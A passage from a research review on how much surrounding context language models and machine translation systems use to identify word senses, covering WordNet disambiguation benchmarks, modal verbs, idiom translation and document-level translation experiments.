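Removing either noun alone lowers the probability by at most 0.10, so each seems unimportant. Removing both lowers it by 0.70. A researcher has to remove the nouns together as well as separately to find that the system uses both. Gradient scores can miss both nouns for a similar reason. A very small change to either may barely affect a probability that the other noun keeps high.

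## How much context do models need to identify a word's sense?

The best current models choose the right sense of an English word from WordNet's list about 95% of the time, and most of that accuracy comes from the sentence containing the word. Philippov and colleagues measured this by running 57 models on 4,861 words in news, fiction and other texts. Each prompt marked one word and numbered WordNet's senses for it, and the model replied with a number. Choosing from a list is easier than defining the word unaided, so the scores are an upper limit on how well the same models would do without the list.

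The team scored the same answers against several sets of labels. The first came with the original test sets, and the second uses corrections that Marco Maru and colleagues published in 2022. For the third, lexEN, three lexicographers reviewed 363 items for which most versions of GPT-5.5 gave answers that differed from the 2022 labels. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. The last column shows scores with WordNet's closest senses merged.

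| System | Original labels | 2022 labels | lexEN | lexEN, coarse senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% | 98.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% | 98.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B (Google, open) | 81.8% | 87.2% | 89.4% | 95.6% |
| Always the most frequent sense | 58.9% | 61.3% | 61.6% | 76.6% |

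The Gemini run dates from June 14, 2026, and the Claude run from July 1. Claude's safety filter blocked 297 items, so an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those. GPT-5.5 scored 95.6% at its highest reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before answering, and 95.2% in a medium-effort run on June 14. The top three models' scores are too close to rank them.

The coarse senses come from Glite, the language-learning company where most of the team works, and the choice of grouping affects the scores. On the 307 reviewed items that stayed in the test, the top three models averaged 66% with WordNet's senses, 87% with Glite's, and 78–81% with three public groupings. Daniel Loureiro and colleagues had tried merging senses in 2021. According to Philippov and colleagues' summary of that work, BERT came close to human accuracy on selected nouns when it had ideal training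 data, but even coarse WSD remained unsolved.

### Adding the neighbouring sentences

GPT-5.5 at high effort scored 94.2% when given only the sentence containing the word. A richer prompt, which included the five sentences before and the one after, raised the score by one point to 95.2%. With the sentence alone, the model scored about 33 points higher than a rule that always picks the most frequent sense. That difference is only a rough measure of how much the sentence helps, because a model given no context might do better or worse than the rule.

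Even that last point does not show the effect of context alone, because the richer prompt also listed synonyms, gave more examples for each sense and asked for the answer in JSON, a structured data format. Philippov and colleagues separated these changes by adding them to the minimal prompt one at a time, but only for two models, both from Google's open Gemma 4 family.

| Added to the minimal prompt | Gemma 4 26B | Gemma 4 31B |
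|---|---|---|
| Five sentences before and one after | +0.91 points | +0.78 points |
| Synonyms for each sense | +0.72 | +0.54 |
| WordNet's code for each sense | +0.01 | +0.31 |
| More structured instructions | −0.44 | −0.27 |
| Answer in JSON | −1.14 | −0.82 |
| Neighbouring sentences and synonyms together | +1.54 | +1.18 |

Adding the neighbouring sentences helped more than any other single change, but the net gain was only about 44 correct answers on the smaller model and 38 on the larger one. A net gain of 44 could mean that the extra text corrected 44 answers and spoiled none, or that it corrected 100 and spoiled 56.

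Sentences in these test sets average about 21 tokens (words and punctuation marks), based on counts in *Are Decoder-Only Language Models Better than Encoder-Only Language Models* (Qorib, Moon and Ng, 2024). Six more sentences therefore add roughly 130 tokens and make the passage about seven times as long, but yield fewer than one extra correct answer per hundred.

The neighbouring sentences accounted for about 46% of the gap between the rich and minimal prompts on the smaller Gemma model and 68% on the larger one. Among other models, the gap ranged from 0.3 points for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to 2.4 for Claude Opus 4.8. These gaps don't reliably measure how much each model used context, because some parts of the rich prompt help and others hurt, and nobody separated their effects for these models.

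An earlier experiment used almost the same test words. *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts containing one sentence with prompts containing three, with the target word in the middle sentence. Most of the 16 models did not benefit from the extra sentences. DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B improved significantly. OpenAI's GPT-4o did slightly worse, but the drop was not statistically significant.

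The wording of the prompt mattered more. Across 20 wordings of the same task, the best and worst differed by about 5 points on average. If researchers change the instructions while adding context, they could easily mistake one effect for the other.

GPT-4o made some errors even when it had the context it needed. In one item, a distracted stranger "started to cross the street against the light" as a van approached. GPT-4o chose the sense of "start" that means to jump in surprise, although the words "to cross the street" rule that sense out.

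Training can also change how much a model gains from context. Philippov and colleagues built a small WSD model that converts the word in its context into one vector and each definition into another, then picks the definition whose vector matches best. Training the finished design without the neighbouring sentences lowered its score by 1.44 points, but adding them to an older design based on BERT lowered that design's score by 0.29.

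Each of those figures comes from a single training run, and repeated runs of the finished design differed by up to 0.6 points. The small loss may therefore be due to chance, while the 1.44-point gain is probably real. A model trained with long passages seems to learn to use them, but the older design did not benefit from them.

### What a gain of under one point can show

Philippov and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the Gemma experiment. In their other comparisons of two runs on the same items, the 95% interval extended about half a point on either side of the estimate. If the Gemma results are similarly precise, the true gains could range from about 0.25 to 1.5 points.

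The real uncertainty is probably larger than the team's intervals indicate, because the team calculated them as if all 4,861 items were independent. The items come from only 23 documents, and words in the same article share a topic and a style. One long article that needs a lot of background can move the average by itself.

Wrong labels are another difficulty. The sentence after the one about the microbe makes the sense of "study" clear, and all three lexicographers and the three leading models chose the "document" sense. But the 2022 label was the activity of investigating, so a model that used the next sentence correctly would have lost a point.

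The new labels fix that item, but 4,554 items still have their 2022 labels. As a rough check, the team compared these labels with the answers of five model families that had not helped select items for review. On 51 items, at least four of the five gave answers that differed from the label, which is more than the 38 or 44 answers gained by adding neighbouring sentences. The models may be wrong about some of these, but correcting labels raised GPT-5.5's score by 3.8 points with no change to its answers, about four times the effect of context on the Gemma models.

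Experts can disagree about fine sense distinctions without anyone making a mistake. The three lexicographers all chose the same WordNet sense for only 35.5% of the 363 reviewed items, which the team had selected because model predictions differed from the labels. When the team merged senses into Glite's groups, the same choices matched on 63.1% of the items.

One of these items contains the phrase "no evidence the jury was driven by passion". Two lexicographers chose the everyday sense of "evidence", grounds for believing something. The third chose the legal sense because the passage is about a court ruling. The legal sense isn't clearly better, and anyone who reads the sentence understands it. If extra context led a model to choose the legal sense too, its score would fall even though it had understood the word.

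In other cases no amount of context is likely to help. WordNet has separate senses of "say" for speaking aloud and for declaring an opinion. The lexicographers disagreed about which sense applied to a scientist quoted in a news article, partly because readers can't tell from the article whether he spoke or wrote the words.

The gains on the Gemma models might therefore come from better understanding, or from better guesses between definitions that mean nearly the same thing. Scoring with coarse senses would help separate these explanations, but Philippov and colleagues report results only for fine senses.

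As with perplexity and CXMI, a small average gain can hide heavy use of context on the few items that need it. Müller and colleagues avoided this problem for pronouns by collecting thousands of examples whose translation depends on a particular noun. A similar collection of examples for words like "study" would give a much clearer answer than an average over ordinary text.

### When the deciding words are in the conversation

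Some words depend on earlier sentences more often than others. "Alex must be at school" can mean that Alex is required to be there or that the speaker has concluded he is there, and nothing in the sentence shows which is meant. Linguists call the first kind of meaning "root" (permission, obligation and ability) and the second "epistemic" (knowledge and belief).

In *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on "may" and "must". One part of the test used recordings of English-speaking mothers playing with two-year-olds. They gave each model the mother's sentence alone, then the same sentence after up to five earlier adult utterances. The utterances average under four words, so this added only about 20 words.

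The researchers compared averages as described in the previous section, using one average vector for each word's root sense and one for its epistemic sense. Among the larger models, GPT-2 and Pythia process text from left to right, while RoBERTa uses the text on both sides of a word. The four small models have the same designs as GPT-2 and RoBERTa but were trained on only about 5 million words, either speech to children or Wikipedia.

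| Model | "May", sentence alone | "May", with earlier talk | "Must", sentence alone | "Must", with earlier talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42% | 64% | 42% | 73% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 64% | 76% | 60% | 78% |
| RoBERTa | 85% | 82% | 86% | 94% |
| Small GPT-2, speech to children | 70% | 76% | 74% | 73% |
| Small GPT-2, Wikipedia | 67% | 57% | 74% | 63% |
| Small RoBERTa, speech to children | 82% | 88% | 83% | 90% |
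| Small RoBERTa, Wikipedia | 76% | 81% | 89% | 91% |

Twenty words of conversation raised GPT-2's score by 22 points on "may" and 31 on "must", and Pythia's by 12 and 18. These gains are many times larger than those on WordNet senses, but the two experiments are not comparable because GPT-2 and Pythia are older and far smaller than the Gemma models, and the sentences here are much shorter.

The results for "may" are also uncertain. The test had only 32 examples, 16 for each sense, so RoBERTa's drop from 85% to 82% amounts to one answer. RoBERTa's 8-point gain on "must" is more convincing because it comes from 296 examples. But 208 of those were epistemic, so always guessing that sense would score 70%. GPT-2's 73% with context is only slightly better, although it identified each sense correctly more than half the time.

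Başar and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit less from context. In these recordings, that is true of the small GPT-2 models, one of which got much worse with context, but both small RoBERTa models improved by 2 to 7 points. The researchers did not run a control with unrelated utterances as context, so part of the gain may come from having any text before the word.

That possibility matters most for GPT-2 and Pythia because their vector for a word reflects only that word and the words before it. In the recorded sentence "They must have run away," the words "have run away" strongly suggest that "must" expresses a conclusion rather than an obligation, but they come too late to affect these models' vectors for "must". RoBERTa's vector does reflect them, which probably explains why it did well without any conversation. The low scores of GPT-2 and Pythia on single sentences therefore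 don't show that they would misunderstand those sentences as a whole.

A second part of the study used 160 invented passages that 25 adults had checked. In one, trolls turn to stone in sunlight, "but the wizard worries that the dwarfs may too". In the passage paired with it, Snow White lives in the castle, and a princess assures someone that the dwarfs may too. Both passages end with the same five words, but "may" expresses possibility in the first and permission in the second.

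The researchers then removed either the opening sentence or the clause about the wizard or princess:

| Model and word | Full passage | Without the opening sentence | Without the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, "may" | 96% | 91% | 85% |
| GPT-2, "must" | 97% | 90% | 78% |
| Pythia, "may" | 95% | 91% | 80% |
| Pythia, "must" | 93% | 89% | 80% |
| RoBERTa, "may" | 100% | 86% | 89% |
| RoBERTa, "must" | 94% | 93% | 86% |

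Removing the nearby clause hurt performance more than removing the previous sentence, except for RoBERTa on "may". A verb such as "worries" is a strong clue, and a reader could usually guess the sense from the nearby clause alone. However, the researchers did not test the shortened passages on people, so some may be ambiguous to human readers too.

### Which vector and which kind of model

Accuracy also depends on which layer the word vectors come from. In *How Much Do Pretrained Language Models Know About Word Senses?*, Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli compared word vectors with the average vector for each sense, using several models that read in both directions. In the best model, Microsoft's DeBERTa-v3, the middle layers (the seventh and eighth) were about 15 points more accurate than the output layer.

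A researcher who examined only the output layer would greatly underestimate how much the model had extracted from the context. Başar and colleagues summed the last four layers of each model, so they could have missed information in earlier ones. It is unclear whether they did, because Teglia and colleagues did not test GPT-2 or Pythia or vary the amount of context.

Models that read in both directions once had a clear advantage in word-sense disambiguation. In 2024, Qorib and colleagues trained a 0.4-billion-parameter DeBERTa-v3 model for the task. It reached an F1 of 81.0, compared with 77.9 for GPT-4 with a few examples in its prompt. The researchers suggested that an encoder, the part of a model that reads text in both directions, helps with word meaning.

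That advantage has since disappeared. On the 2022 labels, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 92.1% and the best specialised system in Philippov and colleagues' comparison scores 86.1%. Reading from left to right is less of a handicap for a chat model because it answers only after reading the whole sentence.

### Answering without the context, or without the word

The opposite experiment is to remove the context and see how many answers survive. Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen (2021), in *Measuring Context-Word Biases in Lexical Semantic Datasets*, did this with BERT. They trained one version on the ambiguous word alone and another on sentences in which a blank replaced the word. A third version received neither, and could learn only how often each answer occurred. They then calculated the share of the benefit of the full input that each part preserved:

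share kept = [score(part) − score(nothing)] / [score(full) − score(nothing)]

In word-sense disambiguation (WSD), BERT achieved 0.35 of the accuracy gain that the full input gives over no input when it saw only the word, and 0.87 when it saw only the context. As a hypothetical example, if BERT scored 40% with no input and 80% with the full input, it would score 54% with only the word and about 75% with only the context.

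BERT could get some items right from the word alone because some senses are much more common than others, and it could learn the usual one from the training data. It needed the word surprisingly little, because it could still look for a definition that fitted the blank. The shares for the word alone and the context alone add up to more than 1 because many items could be answered from either.

The result changed when Liu and colleagues removed that help by making BERT find the right sense in the whole of WordNet instead of among the word's own senses. The context alone then kept only 0.24 of the benefit, and the word alone kept 0.65. How much a model appears to rely on context therefore depends on which senses it has to choose from.

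The team also hid words or contexts from people, though not for WSD itself. In related tasks, such as deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, people usually needed both the word and its context more than BERT did.

Philippov and colleagues' benchmark did not put current models through the same test, but one of its experiments rules out a simple shortcut. The prompts list WordNet's senses with the most frequent first, so a model could do fairly well by favouring the top of the list. When the researchers put the senses in random order, the score for always picking the first one fell from 61.6% to 25.2%, while the scores of the five models they tested barely changed (−0.76 to +0.06 points).

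Even with the random order, a model can still use what it learned in training about which senses are common. It may also have memorized the texts, which have been public for years. A model that memorized an article might recall the rest of it from one sentence, which would make that sentence look more informative than it is and the neighbouring sentences less useful.

### Between two words and a whole sentence

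These studies compared one sentence with several, or all of the context with none. None of them widened the context word by word on a current model. Kaplan's readers did about as well, on average, with two words on each side as with the whole sentence, but these studies don't show how GPT-5.5 or Gemma 4 would do with those four words.

Storer and Zimmerman's word-by-word method comes closest to measuring how much context a model needs, but they did not score word senses. To do so, a researcher would only need to check, after each word, which sense average the vector is closest to. In "She runs a successful company", the closest average for "runs" might switch from the "moving fast" sense to the "managing" sense at "company", or earlier, at "successful".

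For a chat model, the researcher would instead show the target word with one neighbour on each side, then two, and so on, and ask for the sense each time. For each word, the researcher would record the smallest window from which the answer stays correct as more context is added, since a model can guess correctly from two words and then get it wrong with four. Lexicographers would have to judge the same fragments to show which windows gave a person enough context to identify the sense.

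## Does context help a translation system choose the right sense?

The word a translation system writes usually shows which sense it chose, even though it does not pick from a dictionary's list of senses. In "He poured a shot of whiskey", *Gläschen* (a small glass) is a good German translation of "shot", while a system that writes *Injektion* has chosen the medical sense. The example comes from *DiBiMT* (Martelli, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a test set of ambiguous words. With tests like this, nobody has to choose between WordNet definitions that mean nearly the same thing.

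The method works only if the target language has different words for the senses. German *Stelle* can mean a job or a place. English "position" covers both, so translating *Stelle* as "position" doesn't show which sense the system chose. One test set excludes *Stelle* for this reason.

### ContraWSD, MuCoW and DiBiMT

Annette Rios and colleagues built ContraWSD in 2017 from 7,200 German sentences with English translations and 6,700 with French ones. It is a contrastive test set like ContraPro, but its wrong translations mistranslate an ambiguous word instead of a pronoun. For example, if *Stelle* means a job, the correct translation might use "job" and the wrong one "place".

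As with pronouns, a system may pass the test and still produce a different translation when it translates freely. Martelli and colleagues add that a system may reject the wrong versions because they sound awkward rather than because of their meaning. A 2018 successor to the test avoided both problems by checking the systems' own translations of 3,249 sentences, but it covered only 20 German words.

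MuCoW (2019), by Alessandro Raganato and colleagues, is much larger because it was built by software, which searched translated texts for words with several translations and grouped those translations by sense using the multilingual dictionary BabelNet. One version contains more than 200,000 sentence pairs for systems to score, as in ContraWSD. In another, systems translate freely. Software then reduces each translation to dictionary forms and checks it against lists of acceptable and unacceptable words. A translation is right if it contains an acceptable word and no unacceptable one, wrong if it contains an unacceptable one, and unrecognised if it contains neither.

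MuCoW can test many words and languages, but it treats all the synonyms in a group as interchangeable. Martelli and colleagues found this assumption risky when they built DiBiMT. Their annotators rejected almost 60% of the translations that BabelNet offered as correct for a given sentence, and supplied about two thirds of the final correct ones themselves.

The DiBiMT benchmark has 667 English sentences, with manually checked lists of good and bad translations in eight languages. It is deliberately hard: the ambiguous words have 10.6 senses on average, and the intended sense ranks about fifth in frequency among a word's senses. The annotators kept only sentences that make the meaning clear on their own, so a system that fails had the context it needed. But DiBiMT does not also test systems on the words without their sentences, so its scores alone do not show how much a system relied on the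 context.

### Language models against translation systems

DiBiMT's accuracy is the number of good translations divided by the total number of good and bad ones, leaving out translations that match neither list. The last column below shows a second score that gives more weight to rarer senses. All figures are averages over the target languages.

| System | Accuracy | Unrecognised | Weighted towards rare senses |
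|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.1% | 25.2% | 64.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.8% | 36.6% | 60.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.3% | 27.9% | 59.7% |
| DeepL | 65.7% | 15.3% | 54.7% |
| NLLB-200 (3.3 billion parameters) | 57.8% | 33.4% | 48.1% |
| Google Translate | 56.9% | 15.6% | 48.2% |
| OPUS, multilingual | 20.1% | 52.2% | 14.4% |

The top three systems were general-purpose language models, which did better than DeepL and Google Translate although nobody had trained them specifically to translate. But the share of unrecognised translations makes this ranking less certain. If these counted as wrong, GPT-4 would be right on roughly 53% of the items and DeepL on roughly 56%. That comparison would be biased towards DeepL, because the annotators had checked its unrecognised translations and added the good ones to the lists, but had not done this for GPT-4.

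The models are also old. GPT-4's translations date from November 2023, and current models would probably score much higher. GPT-4 got about 70% when choosing senses from a list in a 2024 test, while the best models now get about 95% on WordNet senses. *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?* (Navigli, 2026) concludes that systems still mistranslate less common senses, but the survey's evidence is DiBiMT itself.

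More recent tests cover narrower kinds of ambiguity. In *DITING* (2025), a test of web-novel translation scored by a language model, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o clearly outscored commercial translation systems overall, and ambiguous words and idioms were among their strengths. *VIDA* (2026) covers ambiguities that depend on an accompanying picture. Qwen3.5-27B resolved 57% of the ambiguous terms and Gemma 4 26B resolved 55%, but each resolved all the ambiguous terms in fewer than half of the items. Both models are good at choosing the usual translation, but this helps little when the deciding context is outside the text.

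### Right without reading the context

A system can often choose the right sense by always choosing the most common one. Suppose a word has its common sense in 80% of a test set and a rare sense in the other 20%. A system that ignores the sentence and always translates the common sense scores 80%, the same as a system that reads the sentence and is right 80% of the time on each sense. Only scoring each sense separately distinguishes the two, because the system that ignores the sentence scores 100% on the common sense and 0% on the rare one.

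DiBiMT's results suggest that real systems are somewhere between the two. Average accuracy was 34.5 points lower for senses that rank below ninth in frequency than for a word's most frequent sense. In 76% of errors, systems chose a more frequent sense than the right one, and in 51% they chose the most frequent sense. For "The ship will call in Honolulu tomorrow", many systems translated "call" with verbs for naming or telephoning.

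Translating a rare sense correctly is better evidence that a system used the sentence than translating a common one correctly, because the system's default choice would have been wrong. Failure is harder to interpret, because the system may have ignored the sentence or may have seen the rare sense too rarely in training to learn the right foreign word. The frequency ranking comes from SemCor, a hand-labelled English collection that may not match the text a system was trained on.

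Another way to remove the default is to replace the word. Navigli describes a 2024 experiment in which Yae and colleagues replaced the ambiguous word with a made-up one but kept the original senses on the list. GPT-4's accuracy fell from about 70% to about 56%, and smaller models did little better than chance. A model then has only the context to go on, so part of GPT-4's usual score probably came from knowing the word and its common senses.

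Using context does not always help a system choose the right sense. In *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks*, Emelin, Titov and Sennrich (2020) counted which words tend to appear near each sense of an ambiguous word in a system's training data, then built a test that adds words associated with the wrong sense. For example, mentioning a nurse might lead a system to translate "shot" in "a shot of whiskey" as *Injektion*, German for "injection", even though the drink is the same. A system that makes this mistake uses the context, but only as a collection of associated words.

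### A few topical words before the sentence

Most training data for translation consists of separate sentences without their documents, which makes it hard to teach a system to use wider context. In *Improving Word Sense Disambiguation in Neural Machine Translation with Salient Document Context*, Rippeth, Carpuat and colleagues (2023) tried a simple substitute, grouping English–German sentence pairs from web pages with matching addresses into 9.4 million loose "documents" of 2 to 10 sentences each.

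The researchers took the five or ten most characteristic words from each document, using either tf-idf, which gives high scores to words that are frequent in the document but occur in few others, or YAKE!, a keyword extractor that also considers where the words appear. They put these keywords and a separator before each sentence in both training and testing. In their illustration, the "bank" in "I went to the bank after lunch" is translated as *Bank* (the financial institution) after the keywords "finance money vault checking deposit", and as *Ufer* (shore) after "nature river water forest shore".

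They compared these systems with one that received only the sentence and one that also received a random whole sentence from the same document. They did not use the preceding sentence because the web data did not preserve the order. The test was a subset of 20,545 MuCoW sentences whose documents the researchers could trace. The rarer senses in the table make up 20–40% of a word's occurrences in the training data. The last column gives CXMI, the average gain in the log-probability of the reference translation from adding context.

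| Input besides the sentence | F1, all senses | F1, rarer senses | CXMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.681 | 0.532 | |
| One other sentence | 0.678 | 0.524 | −0.030 |
| 5 words, tf-idf | 0.676 | 0.526 | 0.002 |
| 10 words, tf-idf | 0.682 | 0.549 | −0.012 |
| 5 words, YAKE! | 0.680 | 0.531 | 0.003 |
| 10 words, YAKE! | 0.685 | 0.537 | −0.022 |

Ten keywords helped a little, and tf-idf gave the largest gain on rarer senses, at 1.7 points. Five keywords did not help, although the paper describes the keyword systems as uniformly better. On senses that make up 60–80% of a word's occurrences, every system with context scored 1 to 2 points lower than the one without. These losses are part of the reason the overall gain is so small.

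Adding the whole extra sentence lowered the score slightly and made training take 38% longer. When Rippeth and colleagues examined some errors by hand, they found that the deciding information was often in the input but the system had not used it. In one case, the extra sentence was about people dying of drug-resistant tuberculosis, but the system still translated "target" as *Ziel* (a goal) rather than *Opfer* (a victim). A random sentence is a weak form of context, though, so this result provides little evidence about systems that receive the preceding sentence.

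Three of the five systems with context had a negative CXMI, meaning that on average they assigned the human translation a lower probability than the system without context did. Rippeth and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that confidence falls as source-side context grows. But the systems were trained separately, whereas Fernandes and colleagues used a single system, so the differences may not come from the keywords. Small losses on other words could also outweigh a gain on the ambiguous one. The only two systems with a positive CXMI both used five keywords, and both were worse than the baseline at choosing senses.

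The keywords helped most with short sentences, which contain less context of their own. In the cases the researchers inspected, keywords helped when they showed the topic that decided the sense. Where they hurt, they often summarised the document well but were irrelevant to the ambiguous word. When the researchers added keywords only at test time, to the system trained on plain sentences, translation quality dropped steeply and some translations contained invented text.

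A topic label is an even shorter context. In *DMDTEval*, Man, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of "system", which in a legal text should become Chinese *tǐxì* (a framework) rather than the more literal *xìtǒng*. They told Qwen-2.5-7B which field each English sentence came from, such as law or science. Compared with a plain prompt, this raised average BLEU from 32.4 to 33.0 and average COMET from 84.7 to 85.2. When they labelled the field of every word instead, both scores fell below those for the plain prompt. These scores are averages over all words, so a few corrected senses could easily have little effect on them.

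### Translating one word with and without its sentence

*Translate to Disambiguate* (Kang, Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2023) compares translation with and without context, which DiBiMT does not. The researchers asked language models to translate a single English word into Chinese, French or Spanish, first alone and then with a sentence containing it, such as "The plant sprouted a new leaf". They computed the probability of each correct translation, of the translations of another sense, and of 50 random words from the target language, and checked whether a correct translation had the highest probability.

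| Models | Word alone | Word with its sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual (BLOOM) | 47.9% | 57.5% |
| Mainly English (GPT-Neo family) | 30.2% | 53.2% |

Adding the sentence clearly helped, but scores can rise without the models getting better at choosing senses. Kang and colleagues sorted the errors made without context into disambiguation errors, where the model gave a valid translation of the word in the wrong sense, and translation errors, where its answer was not a translation of the word in any sense. Adding the sentence repaired translation errors at a higher rate than disambiguation errors, for both kinds of model and at almost every size. The exceptions were the smallest English models, for which it repaired few errors of either kind.

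Kang and colleagues found this surprising and did not test why it happens. One possibility is that a sentence about leaves makes random words much less likely but leaves the Chinese word for a factory fairly plausible, because the model strongly associates that word with "plant". The result is a reason for caution about any experiment that adds context and reports only accuracy, since most of a gain might come from better vocabulary in the target language.

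The team then used translation to choose dictionary senses in 18 languages. They had a model translate a word in its sentence, then kept the senses that the word shares with its translation. If the model translates "plant" with the Chinese word for vegetation, only the botanical senses remain. The method did much better on common senses. With GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, the remaining senses included the right one 83.8% of the time when it was the word's most common sense, and 55.7% of the time otherwise. The models had not been trained on labelled senses, so they must have picked up the preference for common senses from ordinary text.

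### Idioms with two readings

A paired test presents the same words in two contexts that require different translations, so a system that always makes its default choice gets one of them wrong. *That was the last straw, we need more* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this with idioms. Each of its 512 items has an ambiguous fragment such as "fell between the cracks", a sentence in which it is literal (a toy and a wooden floor), and one in which it is figurative (a forgotten request for a promotion). GPT-4 drafted the items, and crowdworkers checked which reading each full sentence had.

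To score sensitivity automatically, the researchers had a system translate all three parts and measured how fully the fragment's translation reappears in each of the two full translations:

sensitivity = |contained(*a*, *l*) − contained(*a*, *f*)|

Here *a*, *l* and *f* are the translations of the ambiguous fragment, the literal sentence and the figurative sentence. If the fragment's translation has an overlap of 0.9 with the literal sentence's and 0.4 with the figurative one's, the sensitivity is 0.5. If the system translates the idiom the same way everywhere, the sensitivity is close to zero. A good translation can also score near zero, because some languages have an equivalent idiom with the same two readings, and a system can correctly use it in both sentences.

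Native speakers of Chinese, Korean, Hebrew and Yoruba, one per language, therefore also judged the translations of 50 items. They counted a system as sensitive to context for an item only if it translated the literal sentence literally and the figurative one figuratively. On Chinese, ChatGPT met this standard for 76% of the idioms and Google's PaLM 2 for 72%. Two dedicated translation systems, NLLB and Opus MT, met it for 34.5% and 11.5%, averaged over the languages. These two tended to translate idioms literally regardless of the rest of the sentence, and did the same with the bare fragments.

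The language models' advantage shrank in languages with less text on the web, and ChatGPT's Yoruba translations were nonsense. As with rare senses, the translation systems' failures have two possible causes. The systems may not have used the context, or they may never have learned how to express the figurative meaning.

In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and eight open models on familiar Mandarin nouns that the prompt redefined. For instance, the prompt said that *mǎnóng*, "programmer", means "apple". The models translated each noun into English in a sentence that suited the old meaning, such as one about employment, and in one that suited the new meaning, such as one about ripeness. They used the new meaning in 64% of the sentences that suited the old one and in 86% of those that suited the new one. The sentence therefore changed the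 rate by about 22 percentage points, but the models usually followed the prompt's definition even when the sentence suited the old meaning.

The models also adopted the new meaning less often for familiar nouns, 71% of the time for the most frequent and 79% for the least frequent. When Wu and colleagues weakened the definition from "means" to "may mean", the gap between the two kinds of sentence grew from 22 points to 36, so the models relied more on the sentence when the prompt left the meaning open. All the sentences came from five templates, one for each category of noun, so the size of the effect might differ in ordinary text.

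## How much surrounding text do translation systems use?

In most of the word-sense experiments, the system received a single sentence. Document-level translation systems also receive the surrounding sentences, and they have often scored slightly better than sentence-level ones. But from 2019 on, researchers found that much of the early gain did not depend on the content of the extra sentences.

### Early gains and the noise explanation

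Many early document-level systems had a second encoder, a component that read the neighbouring sentences and passed its output to the part that writes the translation. In *When and Why is Document-level Context Useful in Neural Machine Translation?*, Kim, Tran and Ney (2019) measured the causes of improvement on ordinary test sets, whereas earlier work had mostly relied on a few chosen examples or specialised tests. As noted earlier, they could not trace most of the gains to the context. They also found that a minimal encoding of the context worked well enough and that very long context did not help.

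Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) suggested in *Does Multi-Encoder Help?* that a second encoder can improve translation by adding noise during training. A network with little training data tends to memorise details that don't carry over to new text. Engineers counter this by adding noise, for instance with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each training step. A second encoder can have the same effect because its output varies from sentence to sentence and has little to do with the right translation. The system learns to translate despite the noise, and then does better on new text whether or not the neighbouring sentences are useful.

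To test this, Li and colleagues trained systems with deliberate noise or carefully tuned dropout. Noisy training helped a good deal, especially when training data was scarce, and it set a record on a French–English benchmark. In *Revisiting Context Choices for Context-aware Machine Translation*, Rikters and Nakazawa (2021) found that systems with a second encoder beat an ordinary system even when the context was empty or random, although the true context helped more.

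The noise explanation may be incomplete. *A Case Study on Context Encoding* (2023) confirmed that multi-encoder systems could translate the pronouns in ContraPro well with random context. But the second encoder's output depended on which context it received, and the best results came from mixing the two previous sentences with random ones. These results would make sense if the context supplied both information and useful noise.

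Other researchers blamed the design of the early systems. *Towards Making the Most of Context in Neural Machine Translation* (Zheng, Yue and colleagues, 2020) introduced a system that represents each sentence's immediate surroundings together with the whole document, in both languages. It beat strong baselines by up to 2.1 BLEU points, and the paper's analyses showed that context far beyond the nearest two or three sentences helped. The BLEU gain alone doesn't settle the dispute, because a new design can also change the amount of noise in training. A fair comparison needs a baseline trained with as much noise as the context-aware system.

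### True and false context in nine language models

Large language models learn from far more text than these early systems did, so scarce training data should be less of a problem for them. In *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?*, Mohammed and Niculae (2024) tested nine open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters: two sizes each of Meta's Llama-2 and three model families built on it (TowerBase, TowerInstruct and ALMA), plus EuroLLM, which was trained on 35 languages. They compared these with two conventional translation systems, NLLB, which translates single sentences, and a small system they trained on TED talks with zero to five previous sentences as context.

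The models translated TED talks from English into German and French. The true context was the previous five sentences with their human translations. One control used sentence pairs from a different talk instead, and another used random tokens from the model's vocabulary. The table shows COMET scores for German on a scale of 0 to 100.

| System | No context | Random tokens | Another talk | True context |
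|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 9B | 85.8 | 85.2 | 85.7 | 86.3 |
| TowerInstruct 13B | 85.1 | 84.8 | 85.2 | 85.6 |
| Llama-2 7B | 79.0 | 42.6 | 79.8 | 81.2 |
| Small translation system | 75.4 | 67.9 | 75.3 | 75.4 |

EuroLLM gained half a point from the true context and nothing from text from another talk, so its small gain did depend on having the right text. Its BLEU score was 28.6 without context, 28.8 with text from another talk and 30.8 with the true context.

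Llama-2 13B's BLEU score rose from 2.1 without context to 25.5 with the true context, but it also reached 23.2 with sentences from another talk. Most of the gain therefore came from seeing any examples of English with a German translation. Without the control, the gain would have looked like heavy use of the surrounding text.

Llama-2 7B lost 36 points with random context and ALMA 13B lost 10, so Mohammed and Niculae's results don't support their conclusion that all the models were robust to it. They attribute the robustness to poor use of context, but that doesn't follow, because a careful human translator would also ignore five lines of gibberish. The difference between scores with the true context and with context from another talk is better evidence, and it was about half a point for the strongest models.

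### Good translations with the wrong pronouns

The same study tested pronouns on ContraPro items where the noun the pronoun refers to was one to five sentences earlier. In this test, the control replaced only that noun with one of a different gender. The table shows how often each system produced the right German pronoun when writing its own translation.

| System | No context | Random tokens | Noun's gender changed | True context |
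|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small translation system | 41.7% | 32.6% | 53.5% | 56.2% |
| ALMA 13B | 24.6% | 5.7% | 29.7% | 35.5% |
| TowerInstruct 7B | 29.9% | 14.5% | 27.1% | 30.7% |
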